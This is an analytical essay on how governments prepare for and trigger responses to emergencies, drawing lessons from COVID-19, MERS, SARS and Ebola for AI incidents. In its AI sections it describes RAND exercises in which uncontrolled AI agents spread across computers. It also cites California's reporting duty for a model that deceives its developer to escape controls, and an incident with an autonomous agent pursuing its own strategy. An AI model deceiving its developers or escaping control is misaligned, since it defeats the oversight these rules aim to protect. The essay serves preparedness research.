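An exercise tests a government's plans in use, while the Global Health Security Index measures whether the plans and facilities exist. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the index in October 2019 with the Economist Intelligence Unit. Researchers used public documents to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, on subjects including laboratories, emergency plans, hospitals and political stability, and turned the answers into a score out of 100.

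The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first with a score of 83.5 out of 100, Britain second with 77.9 and New Zealand 35th with 54. The average was only about 40, and the index warned that no country was fully prepared. Over the next two years, the United States had one of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich countries, while New Zealand kept the virus out for most of that time and had almost no excess deaths.

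The first studies to test the index against the pandemic found that countries with higher scores did not fare better. Najmul Haider and colleagues reported in 2020 that scores did not correlate with COVID-19 mortality or with how fast countries detected their first cases. *Rethinking pandemic preparation* (2020), by Toby Aitken and colleagues, found that countries with higher scores had more cases and deaths.

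These comparisons were unfair to the index in two ways. Rich countries tend to score well, and they also test more people and record more of their COVID-19 deaths. Their populations are older too, and COVID-19 is much more dangerous for old people. The usual correction for age compares the deaths a country had with the deaths it would have had if each age group had died at the rate seen in a reference country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference rate is 2% for people over 65 and 0.05% for everyone else. A country of a million people with 20% over 65 would expect

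$$200{,}000 \times 0.02 + 800{,}000 \times 0.0005 = 4{,}400$$

deaths. One with 5% over 65 would expect 1,475. If the older country has 4,400 deaths and the younger one 2,950, the older country looks worse on a simple count, but it did as well as expected, while the younger country had twice as many deaths as expected.

Jorge Ledesma and colleagues made this correction in a 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health*. They used estimates of excess deaths, which include those that governments failed to record as COVID-19, and adjusted for national income. They found that countries with higher scores had fewer deaths than expected for their age structure. This is the best evidence that the index measures something useful, but it depends on estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When the researchers switched to estimates from the World Health Organization and The Economist, which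 rely more on officially reported deaths, the relation did not hold. Several of the researchers had also worked on the index, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

A larger 2022 study in *The Lancet*, co-led by Thomas Bollyky, covered 177 countries up to September 2021. It also corrected for age and under-reporting, and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and one another, and where there was less corruption. The researchers calculated that the world might have had 13% fewer infections if trust in government everywhere had been at least as high as in Denmark, and 40% fewer if trust between people had been. These estimates depend on trust having caused the lower infection rates, but trusting societies differ from others in many ways,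 and the study could not rule out all of those differences as the cause.

How well a government works also seems to matter. Li-Lin Liang and colleagues (2020) compared 169 countries early in the pandemic and found lower mortality where governments scored better on the World Bank's measure of effectiveness, which rates things like the quality of public services and the civil service. Countries that tested more people had lower mortality too.

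These results fit what happened in the United States. It had top marks for detecting disease, but the first test kits the CDC sent out in February 2020 were faulty, and for weeks laboratories could test very few people. The country had the scientists and the laboratories but could not use them quickly. A checklist drawn from public documents would not have revealed this kind of weakness, but an exercise that required laboratories to produce and distribute a new test might have.

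Oxford Insights, a consultancy, publishes a similar index of how ready governments are for AI. It mainly measures their ability to use AI in public services, so a government could score highly without knowing how to get a dangerous system switched off. An index of readiness for AI emergencies could record whether officials have the legal power to order a shutdown and a contact at each AI company. To avoid the weakness of the health index, it would also have to record when officials last tried using that power and those contacts.

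### RAND's exercises on advanced AI

RAND has run the largest known set of exercises on AI emergencies, called "Day After AGI". Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player-hours. Each run lasts two hours, so the average run had about 13 players. Players need no preparation, and the designers kept the exercise short so that they could repeat it with many different groups.

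RAND uses games because nobody yet knows which facts and relationships matter most in an AI emergency. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that the United States will probably make much of its AI policy in response to crises, because the effects of AGI are too uncertain to legislate for in advance. Players act as senior officials on the committee that advises the president on national security. In the first turn, a massive cyberattack hits the country and nobody can tell who is responsible. About a week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive are spreading through the world's computers.

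Another scenario, about an AI-made virus, is the closest to a pandemic exercise. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts.

| Scenario | Runs reported | What happens | What players wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China announces a $200 billion effort to build AGI within a year, and an American company claims that it already has | A way to verify the claim, arrangements for working with AI companies, quick analysis and faster decisions |
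| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack turns out to come from uncontrolled AI agents | Quick identification of the attacker, rapid analysis of AI models, backup systems for infrastructure and a response plan |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons | Above all, better biological surveillance and early warning |

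Some of these answers follow from the scenarios. Robot Insurgency hid the attacker's identity in the first turn, so players were bound to ask for it, and players facing a virus will want better surveillance of viruses. Results that recur across different scenarios are more telling. In both Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency, players needed technical experts who could quickly judge what an AI system was and what it could do, and saw that most of those experts work for AI companies. Players in Robot Insurgency added that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information about how the AI was behaving.

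Players who blamed China for the attack wanted responses that were incompatible with those favored by players who blamed terrorists or a rogue AI. A president who guessed wrong could retaliate against a country that was also under attack. Participants in Alice and Cygnus did not face this problem because they knew from the start which disease they were dealing with.

Exercises like these can reveal questions that planners have not thought of and show where informed people disagree. They cannot show how likely the scenario is, and Girven describes their aim as "not prediction but preparedness". They also cannot show whether the measures that players ask for would work. Many players in Robot Insurgency thought it might be almost impossible to respond once the agents had spread so widely, but they formed that impression in an hour or two, from a situation that RAND had written. Organisers can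 check a pandemic scenario against epidemiology and past outbreaks, but for loss of control they have only incidents on a far smaller scale. Smith and colleagues say they will need many more runs of each scenario before they judge which policies are best.

RAND also has no power to act on what it learns. It published its reports for policymakers and the public, who don't have to respond. The wish for a response plan in Robot Insurgency and the 12 actions from Exercise Alice both describe a problem clearly, but nobody is responsible for solving either one.

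### Have governments run their own?

The nearest examples are two American exercises on the security of AI systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, ran the first in June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Virginia, where more than 50 people from government and industry worked through a cyber incident involving AI. About 150 people attended the second in San Francisco that September. CISA used both to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies should share information about such incidents. These exercises led to better follow-up than Alice or Cygnus did, probably because the task was small and CISA could do it by itself. But the playbook is voluntary, and it deals mainly with familiar kinds of cyberattack, carried out by people.

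No government appears to have published the results of an exercise on loss of control, although some may have held one in secret. Britain has an opportunity to do so, because ministers have promised to hold a major national exercise every year and publish its findings. Officials could use one of the loss-of-control scenarios already in the science department's risk register. Engineers from AI and cloud companies would need to take part, because RAND's players found that the government lacked their knowledge. The organisers could ask them to do some of the real work, such as finding every copy of a test model that the exercise team had placed on several companies' computers, and time how long it took.

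## Who should be in charge, and what should trigger an emergency response?

Both an exercise with AI companies and a real emergency would need someone in charge. Britain's health department had led the planning for a pandemic, but in 2020 the Prime Minister's office and the Cabinet Office soon took over coordinating the response. Governments have since argued about whether central offices like these should also lead the preparation, and how bad a situation must look before they step in.

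### Britain's lead-department model

Each risk in Britain's register has a lead department, the one that handles the subject day to day. Hallett recommended abolishing this model for whole-system emergencies, which affect all of government and society at once.

The UK government assigns a risk to one department even when it could cause crises far outside that department's work. The health department also has a health service to look after, so coordinating all the other departments is too big a job for it. A single department also can't settle the trade-offs that preparation involves. If the health department wanted health checks at the border, for example, it would need the Home Office to set them up, and the trade department might reasonably object. Emergencies also cross the UK's internal borders, so someone has to plan with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Hallett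 wanted the Cabinet Office to lead because it can act with the Prime Minister's authority.

The UK Government (2025) kept the model, arguing that the department closest to a sector has the best knowledge and relationships, and that each risk needs a clear owner. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* describes this as a rejection, though ministers accepted a larger role for the Cabinet Office. By July 2025 the Cabinet Office was co-leading planning for every whole-system risk, according to the UK government. The central plans for catastrophic risks include "indicative thresholds" for moving to a response led by the Cabinet Office, but the Prime Minister still decides. The UK Government (2026) says the crisis manual now recommends two Cabinet committees in an emergency, one for strategy and one for operations.

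The government has a point about expertise. In a national power cut, the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore supply while the Cabinet Office coordinated everyone else. But Britain has tried joint leadership, and the jointly led Pandemic Flu Readiness Board went a year without meeting. Central control can also go badly. Hallett's second report found a "toxic and chaotic culture" at the heart of the UK government during the pandemic, and ministers at the centre largely bypassed the Cabinet.

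AI fits the lead-department model worse than pandemics do. A 2022 review for the government, which Hallett quotes, found that the approach can stall in "novel forms of crisis which do not sit neatly with a single department". An AI emergency might look at first like a cyber attack, a banking failure or an outbreak of disease, and a different department leads on each. The Cabinet Office's new thresholds might not help, because officials wrote them for catastrophic risks in the register, which doesn't list AI as an acute risk.

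### What other countries' reviews recommended

Australia and New Zealand both concluded that the centre of government needed a permanent role. An independent panel's *COVID-19 Response Inquiry Report* (2024), written for the Australian government, recommended that federal and state governments write down who is responsible for what in a health emergency and agree on triggers for starting and ending meetings of the National Cabinet, the body of federal and state leaders that Australia improvised in March 2020. The panel also called for a national centre for disease control. An independent centre opened in January 2026 to advise ministers, who still make the decisions.

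New Zealand's Royal Commission reported a month after the Australian panel. It praised much of the country's early response but found that the government had struggled to plan beyond the immediate crisis. It recommended a function in a central agency, with its own scenario planning and modelling, to coordinate preparation for pandemics and other national risks.

*Lessons from the Covid War* (2023), by the Covid Crisis Group, 34 experts led by the historian Philip Zelikow, describes a US public health system split among thousands of state and local agencies, with nobody in charge of the whole. It also criticizes the White House's 2016 pandemic playbook, which listed questions for officials to ask but didn't explain how to do the work. Even a president with full authority over that system would have had few tools to use.

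### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

No government is in charge of an international outbreak, so countries have agreed rules for raising the alarm. Under the International Health Regulations, officials assess an outbreak by asking four questions. Is the impact serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Could it spread to other countries? Could it lead to restrictions on international travel or trade? If any two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO. It must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza.

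The WHO's director-general then decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The regulations define this as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. He must consult a committee of outside experts, though the decision is his. After a declaration he can issue recommendations, for instance on travel, but countries are free to ignore them.

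The committee on COVID-19 first met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split roughly in half over whether to declare an emergency. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare one until the committee met again on 30 January, when there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the WHO's handling of the pandemic, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria at the first meeting.

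The eight-day delay probably mattered less than the inaction that followed. The Independent Panel found that most countries then waited to see what would happen, and called February 2020 a lost month. Many governments reacted more strongly on 11 March, when Tedros used the word "pandemic", although the word had no legal meaning in the regulations at the time.

Countries have since added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", through amendments agreed in June 2024. These came into force in September 2025, except in countries that had rejected them, including the United States. The WHO director-general can declare a pandemic emergency when a disease is spreading widely across several countries, exceeds their health systems' capacity, causes substantial social and economic disruption, and needs a rapid response from whole governments. A high risk of the first three is enough, so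 he could declare one before hospitals fill. That would have been useful in February 2020, but he still couldn't order anyone to act.

The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted in May 2025, explicitly states that the WHO may not direct national laws or require lockdowns. Countries left the most contested subject to an annex, which will set out how they share samples of new pathogens and the vaccines that companies make from them. They can't sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, which negotiators were supposed to finish by May 2026. Then 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

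### What acting late cost Britain

Hallett's *Module 2 Report* (November 2025) covers decisions by the UK's four governments during the pandemic and sums up the response as "too little, too late". Like the Independent Panel, she calls February 2020 a lost month. Ministers knew that in the worst case up to 80% of the population could be infected, and that the test-and-trace system could not cope, but they did not speed up their response. They announced voluntary measures on 16 March and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. Hallett does not argue for lockdowns, and thinks earlier voluntary measures might have made the lockdown shorter or, conceivably, unnecessary.

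Her most quoted finding is that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 (48%) fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. The number comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (2021), in which Knock, Whittles and colleagues fitted a model to English data on deaths, hospital patients, test results and antibodies, then changed the lockdown date in the model.

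| Lockdown date | Estimated deaths in England to 1 July 2020 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| As it happened | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

On these figures, acting a week earlier would have saved between 10,000 and 33,000 lives, and waiting another week would have led to about 84,000 more deaths. The second number is so much larger because infections were doubling every few days.

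In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (February 2026), the Office for Statistics Regulation objected that the Inquiry's summary said modelling had "established" the effect, which no model can do. The regulator also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the calculation had moved the voluntary measures a week earlier along with the lockdown, so the 23,000 is an estimate of the effect of moving both. The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the wording was too definitive, but stood by the conclusion that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives.

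*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* also modelled introducing both sets of measures a week earlier, and estimated that this would have meant 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June and a full lockdown of 35 days instead of 69. An earlier version of the first model, in Imperial College London's *COVID-19 in England*, estimated 21,000 fewer deaths.

Sceptics doubt that the effect could be anything like this large. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) cites a review of many studies in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by about 3% on average. It also cites a comparison of countries in which those that acted earlier did no better. Such studies mostly measure the effect of compulsory orders beyond the changes people had already made voluntarily. A small average effect is compatible with a large benefit from taking every measure earlier, while infections were growing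 rapidly. Still, the models assume that people would have responded the same way to the same orders a week earlier, when far fewer had died, and nobody can check that.

Knock and colleagues add that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, because fewer people would have been immune, unless the government had also moved the autumn measures forward. A count that stops in July would miss the deaths from that larger wave. The evidence that delay caused deaths is strong, but 23,000 is only a rough estimate of how many.

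### Two false alarms

A government that always acts early will sometimes respond to a threat that never develops. In February 1976, an influenza virus that scientists thought was related to the 1918 virus infected army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. President Gerald Ford announced in March that the government would vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccination began in October, although nobody had found the virus spreading beyond the base.

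More than 40 million people received the vaccine in ten weeks, but the expected pandemic never came. Officials stopped the campaign in December because some of those vaccinated had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis. Later studies estimated about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than 400 in all.

The new health secretary asked two Harvard academics, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they criticised officials for deciding to make a vaccine and to inject it in a single step, and for not agreeing in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. They did not blame officials for taking the threat seriously. Scientists had privately put the chance of a pandemic at about 2% to 20%, but nobody had given the president a figure. He could have ordered the vaccine in March, stored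 it, and waited for signs of spread before starting injections.

The 2009 pandemic was real but mild. Several European governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect when the WHO declared a pandemic, which it did that June. The WHO's definition depended on how far the virus had spread, not on how severe it was. France ordered 94 million doses, later cancelled 50 million, and vaccinated fewer than one in ten of its people. Deirdre Hine's review found that Britain's response cost £1.2 billion and that 457 people there died. She also found that one of Britain's two main vaccine contracts had no break clause, so the government had to negotiate its way out of doses it no longer needed. One of the vaccines also caused narcolepsy, a lasting sleep disorder, in about one in 55,000 of the English children who received it.

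Critics at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger and hiding its advisers' links to drug companies. A review committee chaired by Fineberg, who had also studied the 1976 campaign, reported in 2011 that it had found no sign of commercial influence on the WHO's decisions, but it faulted the WHO for failing to take severity into account. American researchers later estimated that the virus, though described as mild, killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people worldwide in its first year, most of them under 65.

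The affair probably made later governments more cautious. French critics mocked the health minister for buying too much, and over the next decade France let its stock of surgical masks fall from about a billion to 117 million. Budget rules and doubts about who should hold the stock also contributed to the decline.

A simple rule shows how much certainty a government needs before it acts. Suppose a step costs *C* if the alarm turns out to be false, and waiting costs an extra *L* if the danger is real. With a probability *p* that it is real, acting is better when $pL > (1-p)C$, or

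$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

Each step therefore needs its own trigger. Making a vaccine costs far less than a pandemic, so a few per cent chance of a pandemic is enough to justify making one. Injecting 200 million healthy people costs far more if the alarm is false, so it makes sense to wait for the first signs of spread, which delays vaccination by only a few weeks if the vaccine is already in store.

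### Who has to report an AI incident

To use triggers like these for AI, governments need something like disease surveillance. Tests of new models can find a dangerous ability before anyone uses it, and officials can learn from incident reports what has gone wrong in use. Both sources are incomplete. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, notes that outsiders have checked few of the developers' own tests. Incident reports depend on companies noticing a problem and reporting it.

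Three laws now require developers of the most capable models to report.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
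| Who receives the report | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Official powers | Demand information, test the model, require its restriction or withdrawal, impose fines | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

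In the EU, developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" have had the duty since August 2025, though those with older models have until August 2027 to comply. A separate duty for "high-risk" uses, such as medical devices or recruitment software, was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU moved that year to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027 or later.

All three laws put the duty to report on developers, who often see only part of what happens. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compared the European and Californian rules with the reporting rules in health, finance and aviation, and found that both laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. In California, a company must report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The weights are the numbers that make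 up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it, but the company is unlikely to learn what the thieves do with them. The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires harm in nearly every case, though its voluntary code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious security breaches, including theft of weights.

California makes one important exception. A company must report a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, even if nobody has been hurt. The rule applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and points to a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Of all these rules, this one is closest to the WHO's list of diseases that countries must report after a single case.

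### Companies' own thresholds

The largest developers also set their own triggers in frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a company names dangerous abilities, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, tests each new model for them, and says which safeguards it will add if a model has any of these abilities. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests that China could base the prevention and warning phases of its emergency system on policies of this kind.

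But a company can change its policy when it becomes inconvenient. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the world might end up less safe. It now promises regular public reports on risk instead. The argument has some merit, since a lone pause would let rivals catch up. But a trigger that works only if competitors agree to it isn't much use as an emergency rule, which is a reason for governments to set one for everybody.

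SB 53 makes these policies partly binding. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and California can fine them if they don't. Developers may rewrite the framework, provided they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore still lower its thresholds, as long as it does so publicly.

These policies also mostly cover what a company does to its own model. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds in them for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. A company could recognize that it had a serious problem and follow its policy exactly, yet have no agreed point for calling the government.

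### Testing a set of triggers against real incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried to write the missing rules for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Their proposal, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), has eight criteria, which officials would apply in order. Gomez and Machado summarise it in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*.

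Officials first check that AI helped to cause the incident and that no exclusion applies, such as the one for military use. Three kinds of incident then go straight to an international response, even if no one has been harmed: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. Officials group the remaining incidents with earlier ones that had the same cause, and rate the harm on a scale from 1 to 5. They also escalate any incident at level 4 or above that other countries must help to contain. The last two criteria cover near misses and permanent damage that affects other countries. A near miss leads to an alert, which means sharing information without a full response.

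The researchers tried the framework on ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation, including a state's cyber-espionage campaign that used AI. Two led to alerts and three to no action. The framework worked best on sudden, severe events with an obvious cause, and worse on harm that builds up slowly.

One case was psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. No single conversation would trigger an emergency response, but a rule that counted them all together would trigger one permanently. Gomez and colleagues borrow a solution from banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm only when losses exceed an agreed level. An AI regulator could likewise watch for a sudden change in the rate of harm. This approach would suit the chronic risks that Britain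 analyses but has no trigger for.

The test was a useful first step, but it covered only ten incidents, and the people who wrote the criteria also chose the cases and judged the results. Some classifications depended on judgement. On the detailed severity scale, neither the chatbot case nor one about sexual deepfakes reached level 4 in any single category of harm, yet the researchers classified both as escalations after combining many small harms. Officials under pressure could easily have decided otherwise. The only loss-of-control case, an autonomous agent that pursued its own strategy, most resembles the feared emergency, but it was classified as an alert, the middle category.

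More rules would not fix every gap. Gomez and Machado point out that some government influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's records, and only intelligence agencies and journalists found them. An emergency trigger that depends on company reports would miss these campaigns.

### Who can act on a report

California's Office of Emergency Services normally deals with fires and earthquakes. It can receive a report about a model and pass on a summary, but SB 53 gives it no power to have the model switched off. The EU AI Office can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but the process includes requests for information and chances to reply, and nobody has shown that it could be completed in a day. Britain has not passed a comparable law, and its AI Security Institute can test models only if the companies agree.

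In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting communications or supplies of food, water or energy. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30. Ministers could probably use these powers to issue an order to a data centre. But the government relied on public health law instead in 2020, so officials have little experience of using them, and it would be risky to wait for an emergency to find out what a court would allow in an AI shutdown order.

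The rule from the false alarms helps decide which powers officials should be able to use and how early. The figures below are illustrative.

| Step | Cost if the alarm is false | Extra loss from waiting if it is real | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call in the company's engineers and preserve the records | $1 million | $1 billion | 0.1% |
| Suspend one model for a week | $1 billion | $20 billion | 4.8% |
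| Suspend all of a large company's models | $10 billion | $20 billion | 33% |

An official should be able to take the first step on a weak signal, without asking a minister. The last step needs much stronger evidence and approval from somebody accountable to voters, because hospitals, banks and millions of people might depend on the AI models involved. In 1976, vaccine makers needed months between the first and last steps, so officials could have reconsidered if they had planned to. An AI incident could allow only hours. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. A plan for loss of control would therefore have to settle in advance who can isolate a system, who must help, and which steps can go ahead while ministers are still being briefed.

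These questions are harder to settle internationally, because AI has no equivalent of the WHO's director-general. After a summit with China in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported that month. This is the nearest thing the two leading countries have to a shared alert system, but neither government appears to have published criteria for using it. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends contacting the other side through such a channel before publicly blaming anyone, which would have helped the players in RAND's exercises who accused China too soon. The think tank Chatham House argues that governments should also draft agreements in advance for particular kinds of crisis, since improvising everything would take too long. Experts who met in Athens, whose discussions fed into The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention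 Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), wanted governments to agree on "red lines" for unacceptable uses and behaviour, then use incident reports to refine and enforce them.

Even good criteria won't work if reporting is punished. When South African scientists promptly told the world about the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. An AI company that reports a near miss may likewise expect lawsuits, lost customers and a falling share price, and a government may fear revealing how capable its systems are. Aviation investigators deal with this problem by examining near misses without assigning blame. California exempts AI incident reports from its public records law, which reduces the risk to companies but makes it harder for outsiders to see whether anyone acted on the reports.

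## Do smaller outbreaks teach governments to handle larger ones?

Reporting a near miss is useful only if it changes what someone does. Several governments dealt with small outbreaks of dangerous diseases in the years before COVID-19, and some learned much more than others.

### South Korea after MERS

On 20 May 2015, South Korean doctors diagnosed MERS in a man who had returned from the Middle East 16 days earlier and had since visited several clinics and hospitals. When one hospital asked for a test, officials at first refused because he said he had been to Bahrain, which had reported no cases. Hospitals could not run the test themselves because regulators had not approved a commercial kit and the national laboratory confirmed cases. The government also refused until 7 June to name the hospitals where people were catching the disease, so patients and visitors kept going to them. One patient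 infected about 80 others in a single emergency department. In all, 186 people fell ill, 38 died, and officials quarantined nearly 17,000.

Legislators began amending the infectious disease law in July, less than two months after the first diagnosis. Over the next year or so, the government responded to most of the failures with a specific change for each.

| Failure in 2015 | Change | Use in early 2020 |
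|---|---|---|
| Hospitals had no approved test | Regulators may approve a new test provisionally in an emergency | First COVID-19 test approved on 4 February, 15 days after the first case |
| Investigators depended on what patients remembered | Health officials may obtain phone location, card payment and travel records | Officials checked patients' movements against the records |
| The government hid the names of hospitals | Officials must publish where patients went | Websites and text messages listed the places and times |
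| The disease agency was too junior | Its head became a vice-minister, with more investigators and a 24-hour operations centre | The agency ran the response from the first case |

Emergency test approval probably mattered most. On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four known cases, officials called about 20 companies to a meeting and promised fast approval for a working test. By the end of February, laboratories were running more than 10,000 tests a day. The disease agency's specialists had also worked through an exercise in December 2019 in which a family brought an unknown pneumonia back from China.

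The tracing powers harmed patients' privacy. Local governments published so much detail about them that neighbours could identify some, and the national human rights commission objected in March 2020. When the virus spread through Seoul nightclubs that May, some of them popular with gay men, many customers were afraid to come forward, so the city offered anonymous tests.

Officials also could not learn from MERS, which infected 186 people, how to handle thousands of patients. Their initial policy was to hospitalise every COVID-19 patient, as they had with MERS. When a church cluster spread through the city of Daegu in late February, about 2,000 people were soon waiting for a hospital bed, and some died at home. The government had to devise a new policy during the emergency, and in early March it moved mild cases to converted dormitories and training centres.

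### Taiwan after SARS

SARS made 346 people ill in Taiwan in 2003. That April, the authorities sealed a Taipei hospital with about a thousand patients, staff and visitors inside, before they had a proper plan for separating the infected from everyone else. Afterwards, legislators rewrote the disease control law, and the government opened a permanent command centre where one official could direct several ministries during an epidemic.

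Taiwan still had these arrangements 17 years later. Health officials started boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers on 31 December 2019, the day the WHO learned of an unexplained pneumonia there. The government activated the command centre on 20 January, a day before Taiwan's first case, and banned the export of masks four days later. It then bought up the domestic supply, rationed it and paid for new production lines, which raised output from about 2 million masks a day in January to more than 10 million by April. Officials also linked travel records to the health insurance database so doctors could see whether a patient had recently been abroad. Seven people in Taiwan had died of COVID-19 by the end of 2020.

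Taiwan did worse at vaccination, which SARS had not required because it disappeared before anyone had finished a vaccine. Taiwan was slow to get COVID-19 vaccines and had vaccinated only about 1% of its people when the virus began spreading widely in May 2021. When the more contagious Omicron variant arrived the next year, many of the oldest people were still not fully vaccinated, and about 14,000 people died.

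### Canada and the United States

Canada had a worse SARS outbreak than Taiwan by some measures. About 440 people in Canada had confirmed or suspected SARS, mostly around Toronto, and 44 died. Two official inquiries followed, and the Ontario one urged the province to protect health workers without waiting for scientific certainty about how a disease spreads. The federal government created a national public health agency in 2004, and Ontario bought 55 million N95 masks.

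Canada drew much the same lessons as Taiwan but did not maintain what it had built. Most of Ontario's masks had expired by 2020, and the province had not replaced them. The federal system that scanned world news for signs of outbreaks had stopped issuing alerts in 2019, after managers began requiring senior approval for each one. Canada's auditor general found in 2021 that the public health agency had rated the risk from the virus as low until mid-March 2020.

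For the United States, the warning was Ebola. In September 2014 a Dallas hospital sent home a man who had the disease, and two of his nurses caught it after he returned. That December Congress provided $5.4 billion, much of it for the response in West Africa. Part of the domestic share paid for special treatment units, which suited a disease that spreads through contact with very sick people and reaches the country in one or two travellers at a time. The units were of little use against a virus that people without symptoms could pass on.

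The United States already had a law on emergency tests like South Korea's, passed in 2004, but in February 2020 that law slowed testing down. Hospital laboratories could normally use tests they had developed themselves, but once the government declared an emergency, they needed the regulator's approval first. The regulator did not relax this requirement until 29 February, by which time American laboratories had run only a few thousand tests in total. South Korean officials had similar powers, but they had seen in 2015 what happened when hospitals couldn't test, and they used their powers to bring companies in.

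### Did the warnings make the difference?

These cases suggest that a smaller outbreak helps most when officials respond with powers and equipment that would also work against other diseases, and then maintain them. The United States prepared for another Ebola, and Canada let its general preparations lapse. South Korea and Taiwan avoided both mistakes, at least for testing, tracing and masks. But four cases are too few to establish this, and two countries with no comparable outbreak also did well.

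| Place | Earlier warning | Recorded COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | SARS, 2003 | under 0.1 |
| New Zealand | No outbreak | 0.5 |
| South Korea | MERS, 2015 | 2 |
| Japan | No outbreak | 3 |
| Canada | SARS, 2003 | 41 |
| United States | Ebola, 2014 | about 105 |

Japan fits least well with the idea that smaller outbreaks prepared governments for larger ones. It tested far fewer people than South Korea, but its death rate was similar. People in both countries were used to wearing masks, and few were obese, which lowers the risk of dying. Mask-wearing and low obesity may explain a good part of the gap in death rates between East Asia and North America.

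Geography also helped. Taiwan and New Zealand are islands, and South Korea's only land border is closed, but Britain is also mostly an island and did badly. Border policy explains the success of Taiwan and New Zealand better than that of South Korea, which in February 2020 barred travellers only from Hubei, the province around Wuhan. Italy's ban on all flights from China at the end of January did little good because the virus was already spreading inside the country, which had Europe's first large outbreak within a month.

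Trust in government was linked to lower infection rates in the 177-country study described earlier, but South Koreans did not trust their government much before the pandemic. MERS had damaged that trust, partly because of the secrecy over hospitals. The duty to publish patients' movements was meant to repair it, so some of the trust in South Korea may have resulted from the reforms.

The warnings therefore explain the speed of South Korea's and Taiwan's responses better than they explain the number of deaths. One can trace South Korea's test approval on 4 February 2020 back through the change in the law to the failure in 2015.

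### The argument over AI warning events

People who expect AI to develop gradually often find this reassuring because they think weaker systems would cause visible harm first, prompting governments to regulate before the dangerous systems arrived. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, questioned this reasoning early in the COVID-19 pandemic in a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety discussion site.

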